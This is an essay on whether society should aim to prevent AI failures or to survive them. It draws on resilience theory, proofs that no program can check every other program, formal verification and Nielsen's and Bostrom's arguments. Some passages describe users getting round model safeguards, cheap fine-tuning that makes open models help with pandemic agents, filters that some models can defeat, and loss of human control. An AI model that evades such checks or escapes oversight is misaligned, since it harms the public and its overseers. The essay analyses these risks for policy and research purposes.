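# Resilience or Perfect Safety: Should Society Aim to Survive AI Failures or to Prevent Them All?

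## What preventing failure and surviving failure each mean

Prevention and resilience are two strategies for handling the dangers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Prevention means trying to stop dangerous failures or misuse before they start. Resilience means preparing society to withstand failures, recover and stay in charge of its own future, on the assumption that some failures will happen anyway. Nearly everyone in the debate wants some of both, but they disagree about how far to trust each and which dangers would leave anyone able to recover.

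Software security offers a small-scale example of the choice between preventing failures and surviving them. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, the reporter Otto (2026) describes finding a real security flaw in six hours with two free AI models, although he does not write code. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 installations. Flaws of this kind let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party confirmed the flaw 24 hours after he reported it. Otto thinks thousands of people are discovering that they can do the same, and that some of them mean harm.

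To prevent failure, the model's developer could train it to decline such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give the strongest version only to vetted security firms. But a defender would make the same request as Otto, so a model that refuses Otto would also refuse the defender. And some capable models can no longer be recalled. In July, *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (Constantin, 2026) described Cisco's Antares models, which find bugs on the user's own machine. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them.

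Someone who puts resilience first takes the model's availability as given and works on the software. The same ability can be used to find flaws and repair them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November 2026, reports a run that produced patches for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 each. But a patch protects people only once it is installed on their machines, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes that were public, but not yet in users' browsers, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. So the work includes delivering updates faster and preparing backups and fallback procedures for systems that aren't patched in time.

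That work is already heavy, and it is growing. Monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Microsoft alone fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Defenders have little time to do this work, because 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

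### The two goals at their strongest

Prevention covers alignment training (making a system act as its developers or users intend, or in line with human values), safeguards on finished models, limits on who gets access, and bans on development. Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm after those measures have failed. The goal of a resilience strategy is a survivable society, in which no single AI failure or attack can destroy everything or permanently end human control of the future.

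The case for prevention is that people can learn from most failures and do better next time, but not from extinction or from losing control of AI systems for good. Planning to cope with such failures afterwards would not work. One contributor to a collection by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) concludes that survival probably requires international limits on AI "that can outthink us" until alignment technology catches up, and hopes that, if this happens, "we are resilient". This order of priorities, with prevention first and resilience second, is typical. Few defenders of prevention promise a world without AI-assisted fraud or buggy add-ons, but they insist on preventing failures that nobody could repair.

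The case for surviving failure starts from the fact that prevention must work indefinitely, at every developer, in every country and for every copy of a dangerous model. If it fails once, the outcome depends on the other defences in place. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* makes this case about as strongly as anyone does, and deliberately without hedges. It argues that "Detection is more important than prevention" and that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", meaning an AI far more able than people that does not act as they intend. The essay still gives alignment a role, describing it as "robust reasonable compliance", and few on this side want to drop safeguards.

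Another argument for resilience applies even if alignment succeeds. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whoever or whatever uses it. Even a perfectly obedient model, for example, can help a murderer. Supporters of prevention can accept this and conclude instead that nobody should build ASI yet.

The two strategies sometimes conflict, because prevention generally favours letting fewer people have a dangerous capability, while resilience needs many defenders to have it early.

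### Anticipation, resilience and the budworm

The vocabulary of anticipation and resilience is older than the AI debate. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all shortly before a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases in 1979. He defended that view in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. The letter contrasts anticipation, which tries to remove dangers before they occur, with resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". Wildavsky thought that relying on resilience alone would "overload capability for response", so he wanted society to guard against the most likely and most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using several sources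 so that no one breakdown would be crippling. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) states a stronger preference for resilience. He still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that learning from error is usually the better strategy. According to a review by Short (1990), *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the book favours anticipation only when we are confident both that we can predict what will change and that we know what to do about it. Otherwise, society should lean towards resilience, because preventive measures aimed at the wrong danger can do harm themselves and use up resources needed for the right response. The personal essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes an example from the book. Forbidding a drug until someone has shown it to be safe is anticipation,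 while an industry that can quickly develop new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

Two of the book's principles matter for AI. Wildavsky's "axiom of connectedness" holds that safety and harm are intertwined in the same objects and acts, and a commentary from the American think tank AEI argues that it should be central to AI safety debates. Software flaws are a good example, since the same ability to find them helps both attackers and defenders. The "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as when companies go bankrupt and the economy adapts.

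That rule works only if the whole survives when a part fails. Short points out that backups help only when they do not all fail together, and calls the assumptions behind Wildavsky's near-universal preference for resilience "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous". Short also argues that part of the public health progress Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from governments that monitored hazards in advance. Trial and error can also be unfair, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the trial.

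Wildavsky's test favors resilience for advanced AI, because predictability is low and nobody is sure what to do. But the test has no criterion for whether a failure is reversible. Only the exception for large-scale harm can account for irreversible failures, so supporters of both resilience and prevention can quote him.

Wildavsky took some of his support from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that ecologists had tended to confuse. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, quickly and with little fluctuation. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist. Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, but after a run of dry years in mature forest it multiplies rapidly and kills most of the mature balsam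 fir. Spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, can then grow, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is highly resilient because it is highly unstable. Holling found that populations in mild and steady climates stay constant but cope badly with a rare extreme. He warned that managing a fishery for a steady maximum catch might make it more stable but less resilient.

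This is suggestive for AI policy, but Holling's paper also shows that resilience has limits. A small crater lake in Italy kept much the same low productivity while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. It shifted to a different state only after the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, that subtly altered the flow of water. In Holling's more realistic predator-prey models, prey that fall below a minimum density cannot reproduce and die out. Separation can help populations survive. In a laboratory experiment, predatory mites and their prey persisted together only when barriers slowed movement between parts of the enclosure, so that one area could restock another. By the same logic, a society that runs all its essential services on one AI system loses this protection.

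The analogy is also weak because a forest can persist while most of its mature firs die, and no government could ask its citizens to accept such losses. A chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) explains that ecologists use the word resilience in two ways, which reflect a tension between efficiency or constancy and persistence through change. A survivable society needs persistence most. A crisis may change it greatly, provided that people are alive and still decide what happens next.

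### Where society can intervene

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into a planning tool in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They trace harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and wider damage results. Interventions before the first two steps, which they call capability-modifying, change which capabilities exist or who has them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as fixed and reduces the expected damage by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the first harm, or remedying what follows. They base this approach on climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood defences.

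They give three reasons for not relying on the early steps alone. First, training gets cheaper, so more actors can do it. Computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a claimed tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail because users bypass them with prompts, remove them from open-weight models or steal the weights. Third, restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones.

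One of their worked examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure. The table shows the chain for this example, with a power grid as the target.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it or soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The model becomes widely available | Release it in stages, or only through the company's own servers |
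| Use | A small terrorist group turns it on the grid | Avoid: international agreements to prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders |
| First harm | Part of the grid goes down | Defend: AI that finds and patches flaws first, networks for sharing warnings |
| Wider damage | Hospitals lose power, people die, businesses close | Remedy: backup generators, rehearsed restarts of the grid, compensation |

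The boundary between prevention and resilience used here differs slightly from the one Bernardi and colleagues draw. A treaty that deters attackers counts as prevention because it stops misuse from starting, even though governments carry it out rather than developers. Defence and remedy count as resilience, and their practical advantage is that they often work without anyone knowing the cause of the failure. A hospital generator, for example, supplies power whether an attack or a storm caused the outage.

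None of these measures lasts, because the models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps, and define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating it. For the grid, the first step is to identify the danger by testing new models for the ability to break into control systems and collecting reports of real intrusions. The second is to work out possible responses and compare them, including their cost and their effect on useful activity. The third is to put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step.

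Society may adapt too slowly. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them. With AI, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, called the adaptation buffer, may be far shorter. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to work on the models, and warn that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even for a while. The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* likewise asks what the backup plan is for when model safeguards fail, which assumes that those safeguards are the first line of defense.

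### Which failures leave a way back

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The malfunctions category is too broad for choosing between prevention and resilience, because it includes both an unreliable answer and a system that nobody can bring back under control. Sorting failures by how society could recover from them requires four categories.

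| Danger | Example | Can society recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists use AI to black out a city | Usually. Not if a weapon kills so many that nobody can rebuild |
| Accident | An AI system makes a series of bad decisions in medicine or finance | Usually. Perhaps not if the decisions are military and start a major war |
| Sudden loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, and possibly never |
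| Gradual loss of influence | Companies, ministries and armies hand over one decision after another | Early on, yes. Less so with each decision handed over |

"Recover" here refers to society as a whole. The people who die in a blackout do not recover, so even if society counts the blackout as survivable, it still owes them an effort to prevent it.

The last row is the hardest to place. Bernardi and colleagues use it as one of their three examples and suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities act against companies. This works while people run the agencies. But Bernardi and colleagues also expect that the work of AI systems may become too hard for humans to check unaided, so that institutions come to rely on AI auditors too. The agencies would then depend on AI systems to carry out a remedy meant to control AI systems.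 Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any single event that looks like a failure.

The dispute depends largely on how much of the danger comes from failures that society could not recover from, and on whether anyone could recognise such a failure in time to stop it. Several kinds of evidence are relevant. Mathematical proofs can show whether anyone could guarantee an AI system's behaviour in advance. Philosophical arguments address how much weight to give a permanent loss. Simple models show how prevention and resilience combine under stated assumptions. History shows how people coped with earlier dangerous technologies, but it includes only failures that somebody survived to record. Observation of AI systems in use is the most direct evidence, but it covers only today's systems. Scenario studies and forecasts extend further into the future, but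 they depend on the judgement of those who make them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, and governments that wait for better evidence may leave their societies exposed.

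## Whether an AI system can be proved safe

If developers could prove before release that an AI system would never cause serious harm, society would have much less need to prepare for failure. Most general mathematical results on this question are negative, showing that no single method can check every possible AI system. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and for ordinary software they became much easier to produce in 2026.

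### Why no program can check every other program

The negative results go back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that the halting problem has no general solution. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping only if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is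 yes for some programs and no for others.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They asked whether any method could decide if a given program will harm people. A program could run another program in isolation and do something harmful once that program stops. To decide whether the combination is harmful, the method would have to determine whether the inner program stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

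The theorem assumes a machine that can run any program, with unlimited memory, on input as complex as the state of the world. It also sets a demanding standard for containment, since the controller must block every harmful action and allow all the others. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious controller that allows only actions someone has proved harmless, though such a controller would also block many harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because people would want a superintelligent machine to work on problems like epidemics and climate change, which are too open-ended for existing proof techniques. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much usefulness people would give up for a proof.

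Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but there can be too many possible inputs to check one by one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a model with an input of L bits has 2^L possible inputs. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that is about 10^301, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the formal claim that verification is PSPACE-hard where it is decidable, which means computer scientists expect no fast general method for it.

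But an undecidable problem can have solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem of finding the most that a very small program can write before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

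### What a certificate of alignment could cover

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for certifying an AI system's alignment can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractability (it finishes in a reasonable time). The argument applies to systems that must behave well on an open-ended range of inputs.

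Checking even basic properties of simple neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but no one has proved, no such method exists. For AI systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem makes alignment undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether such a system is aligned. Agarwal notes that the theorem does not apply to today's language models, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. The obstacle for these models is the computing time needed to check them.

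The rest of the argument is about testing. In a simple example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is above some threshold. It counts as aligned if it says yes on at least 95% of the range, which means its threshold is 0.05 or lower. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both. Any n tests leave at least one gap of width 1/(n+1) or more. If the cutoff for alignment is in the middle of that gap, a tester who never certifies a doubtful system must reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. That minimum is 5% of the full range with nine tests and 0.05% with 999, and it never reaches zero however many tests are added.

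This holds for a checker that learns about a system only by trying inputs. A checker that could read the system's parameters would find the 0.04 at once. Agarwal's own experiment reads the parameters of a small network that should give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. It uses them to calculate a lower bound on the output across a whole area, which covers infinitely many inputs without testing any. This method certified areas of up to 49% of the region, but from 64% upwards its bounds were too loose to show whether the network met the requirement. The network was only 95% accurate, so some of the shortfall may reflect real errors. The theorem is therefore strongest against claims that rest on testing alone. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure comes from a test set and puts no limit on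 the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### Limits of filtering

A developer who cannot certify a model might instead check its inputs and outputs. Melo and colleagues show that this would work perfectly with a reliable judge of outputs. The system would replace every answer the judge rejected with a harmless default, so the model itself would not need to be trustworthy.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that such a judge is always available. They prove that no input filter that runs much faster than the model can make some language models safe, because the filter cannot distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. They also describe settings in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model. The main proofs assume that certain cryptographic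 calculations have no shortcuts, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later turned into real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. The proofs show that some models defeat every filter, but not that any particular commercial model does, or how often filters fail in practice. They are still a reason not to treat a filter that uses much less computation than the model as a guarantee of safety. A filter as capable as the model would do better, but someone would have to make sure that the filter itself is safe. Ball and colleagues raise this difficulty for Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would check the actions of other AI systems.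 They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if Scientist AI is capable enough to check it.

### Großmann's case against relying on alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann combines these theorems with research on training and on society, and argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not be sufficient.

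Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Judging a system by its consequences doesn't help, because the judgment depends on when it is made. An AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 would have counted as aligned then, but might count as misaligned later if transformers went on to cause severe harm. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Even if developers can manage conflicting objectives without resolving them, he argues, somebody must still keep making the choices. His claim that alignment is not well defined matters least for the worst failures, because people who disagree about most values can agree that AI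 should not kill everyone, and a prevention strategy could aim at that alone.

Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, based on the limits of verification and filtering and two problems with training. The first is that developers train models on a finite number of examples and imperfect measures of what they want, so good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. The second is that useful knowledge often overlaps with harmful knowledge. He accepts that the theorems concern worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may have solutions. The main opposing views he considers are that developers could build systems with guarantees from the start and that approximate alignment may be good enough.

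Großmann argues that alignment is not sufficient because of what can happen after release. In predictive policing, a model sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the model then sends still more officers. This can happen even when the records are accurate. AI can also make applications and public comments so easy to write that offices receive more than they can handle, even though each one is harmless. Großmann cites a study in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that no such study established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The evidence therefore shows only that current safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than that alignment is not sufficient.

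He also answers three objections to this last claim:

- **People and institutions will continue to control AI's effects, as with other technologies.** Großmann replies that institutions adapt to new incentives too, which can create new risks.
- **Developers can design agents to avoid side effects.** This has worked in controlled settings, but he thinks it is much harder in an open society.
- **Alignment only has to prevent catastrophes.** He answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance.

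Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk. He objects to waiting for a complete solution and wants more investment now in making institutions and societies resilient. But his conclusion could also support prevention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, which implies a permanent halt if nobody ever can.

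### How rare failures add up

Großmann argues that approximate alignment is not good enough, because AI systems do so many things that even very rare failures will happen. Suppose a system fails on any one task with probability p. It succeeds on all of n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a billion and n is a billion, this is about 63%.

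The table shows how reliable a system would have to be to do better. The last column assumes a billion tasks a day for a year.

| Chance of failure per task | At least one failure in a billion tasks | At least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 31% |

Testing can hardly establish very low failure rates. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion tasks, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Attackers make this even harder because they look for the inputs on which a system fails.

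The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual situation that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail at once. With the same average failure rate, there would be more days without any failure, but more damage on the bad days. Damage concentrated this way is harder for society to absorb, especially if the backup systems run on the same model.

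The implications of the 63% figure depend on what a failure does. A company can correct a wrong invoice. But if a single failure could permanently end human control, being able to cope with most failures would not help. The same arithmetic would then be a reason to make p far smaller than testing can confirm, or to reduce n by not giving AI systems tasks that could cause such a failure.

### Designing systems that can be proved safe

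Undecidability theorems concern arbitrary systems, but engineers can choose what they build. Melo and colleagues show that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting from components with proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also recommend that every system stop after a fixed number of steps. But a language model that always finishes its answer can become unpredictable when someone runs it in a loop as an agent.

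Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme along these lines. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what people are uncertain about.
- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
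- **A verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof is out of reach, it might give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For an AI-controlled insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin in different patients, and the specification might require that blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The verifier would then have to show that the pump's doses meet this requirement for every possible sensor reading.

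Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but bridge builders already knew what a bridge was supposed to do. For a general-purpose AI system, the world model would have to cover every relevant effect on people, markets and other AI systems, and the specification would need a precise definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest using several specifications at once. Großmann objects that any guarantee is only as good as the world model and specification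 behind it.

Dalrymple and colleagues place an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in the same family. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that AI would soon be good enough at formal verification, the writing of machine-checkable proofs about software, to make provably safe AI practical. They were right that AI would get good at writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

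The other components have advanced less. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the tools. But according to Agarwal, all current methods of evaluating alignment provide statistical assurance at best. Writing specifications and modelling the system were already the hardest part of guaranteed safe AI. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells software verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that these tasks have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce.

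### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Ordinary software is easier to specify than the effects of an AI system on the world. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years.

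The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned these tests, which show only that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, into proofs that cover every input up to a set size. Nobody could test them all, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, as Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them or trust Claude to know the proofs are valid. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. People can therefore rely on a proof about code without first proving anything about the AI system that wrote the proof.

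EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) shows that the guarantees are narrow. The table lists what they cover.

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs that use the libraries, running one thread at a time | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs | Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
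| Computer | A mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip | Other chips, and hardware that departs from the model |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong behaviour without any of these |

Some of these gaps are closing. RISC-V is much less common than x86, the design used in most personal computers and servers. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of an entire Linux program on x86.

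Errors that don't cause a crash are a harder problem. A program may run smoothly while showing one customer another's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break implicit rules about how software should work, and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone must write those rules down correctly before a proof can rule the bugs out.

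Even experts can write the wrong specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticises software by the company Cryspen that implements a US encryption standard. According to Symbolic Software, since August 2024 the formal specification had described a different calculation from the one in the standard. A complete proof would only have confirmed that the software matched the wrong specification. Cryspen has responded, and the two companies remain in dispute. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

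Proved software is also useful to a society that expects prevention of AI misuse to fail. If a library has no memory errors, an attacker cannot exploit one, no matter which AI model they use or whether its safeguards work. Defenders also have fewer urgent patches to install. However, an AI system could still trick an employee into revealing a password.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and planning from the outset how users will adopt the verified versions. AI has reduced the cost of the proofs, but older languages such as COBOL, which are still common, may lack the precise mathematical definitions that a proof requires. Organisations also may not switch to verified code even when it exists. They will need other protections for the software they already run.

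## The argument for making the world safe instead of the model

Proved software makes the world safer without changing any AI model. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks society should look for most of its safety in measures of this kind, which change the world that AI systems act on. Nielsen argued for this in *ASI existential risk* and again in *Which Future?* (2026). The argument has five steps:

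1. Deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do harm as well as good.
2. Advanced AI will bring that understanding much faster.
3. Developers can stop one model from helping with harm, but nobody can do this for every capable model.
4. Dangerous capabilities will therefore spread even if alignment works.
5. Safety must therefore come mainly from changing the world outside the models.

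Quantum mechanics is Nielsen's main example of knowledge that brings both benefits and harms. It led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had the benefits alone. He accepts that logic cannot settle whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm, because the answer depends on how our universe happens to be. Knowledge is not always enough to build a weapon, however. Amateurs produced plausible bomb designs in the 1970s, but they had no fissile material. Where a weapon needs a rare material, governments can control the material after the knowledge has spread.

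Nielsen uses Evo 2, a biological AI model from the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes, to show how easily people can remove safeguards. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But they published the model and its training code, so others could probably add the missing knowledge with further training, a risk the developers mention. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Some organisations, such as a drug company working on gene therapy, will also have respectable reasons to want an unrestricted model.

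This evidence is about open-weight models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse to let users retrain it, so Nielsen's conclusion depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models hold a capability back for as long as that lag lasts, so they would be far more valuable if the lag were ten years than if it were a few months.

Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety. Societies use materials that resist burning, enforce building codes and watch for smoke rather than trying to make matches harmless, and these measures cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. He calls the equivalent work for AI external alignment, which means making the world outside the system safe. The term covers prevention as well as resilience. He counts among its greatest successes the nuclear treaties that the Pugwash conferences of scientists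 helped to bring about, and a treaty that limits weapons is a form of prevention. So someone could accept his whole argument and still put much of the effort into controlling dangerous materials.

### Safety that companies already pay for

Nielsen also argues that much alignment work brings the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race to build more powerful systems. Companies fund such work because customers want it, so Nielsen calls it "market-supplied safety".

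Markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm at once. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm appears late or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Nielsen expects many dangers from advanced AI to be of this sort. A company that sells a model for designing drugs will take credit for the drugs but is unlikely to pay for defences against someone else's misuse of the same techniques.

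The point about underfunding is standard economics, and it holds whether or not alignment speeds anything up. The claim about speed is weaker because it relies heavily on one case, and nobody knows how much later the race would have begun without that training method. The claim also applies to some kinds of safety work better than others. Training a model to follow instructions helps to sell it, while holding a model back reduces sales. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos because it judged the model too dangerous for general release, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described.

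Nielsen does not want developers to stop aligning their models. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but won't win races if the swimmer trains nothing else. He suggests that people working on safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He admits he can't see a complete path to success through the second kind of work.

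### How vulnerable is the world?

All of this assumes there is something terrible for AI to discover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one by luck, and a technology can't be un-invented.

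Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Others would have found the method even if physicists had tried to keep it secret, and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere even if governments had banned it. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

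Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

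Bostrom's remedy is prevention on an enormous scale. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor for suspicious activity. He does not recommend the tag outright, and he leaves discussion of its well-known drawbacks to others. He gives protective technology a smaller role because defending against some dangers may always be harder than causing destruction.

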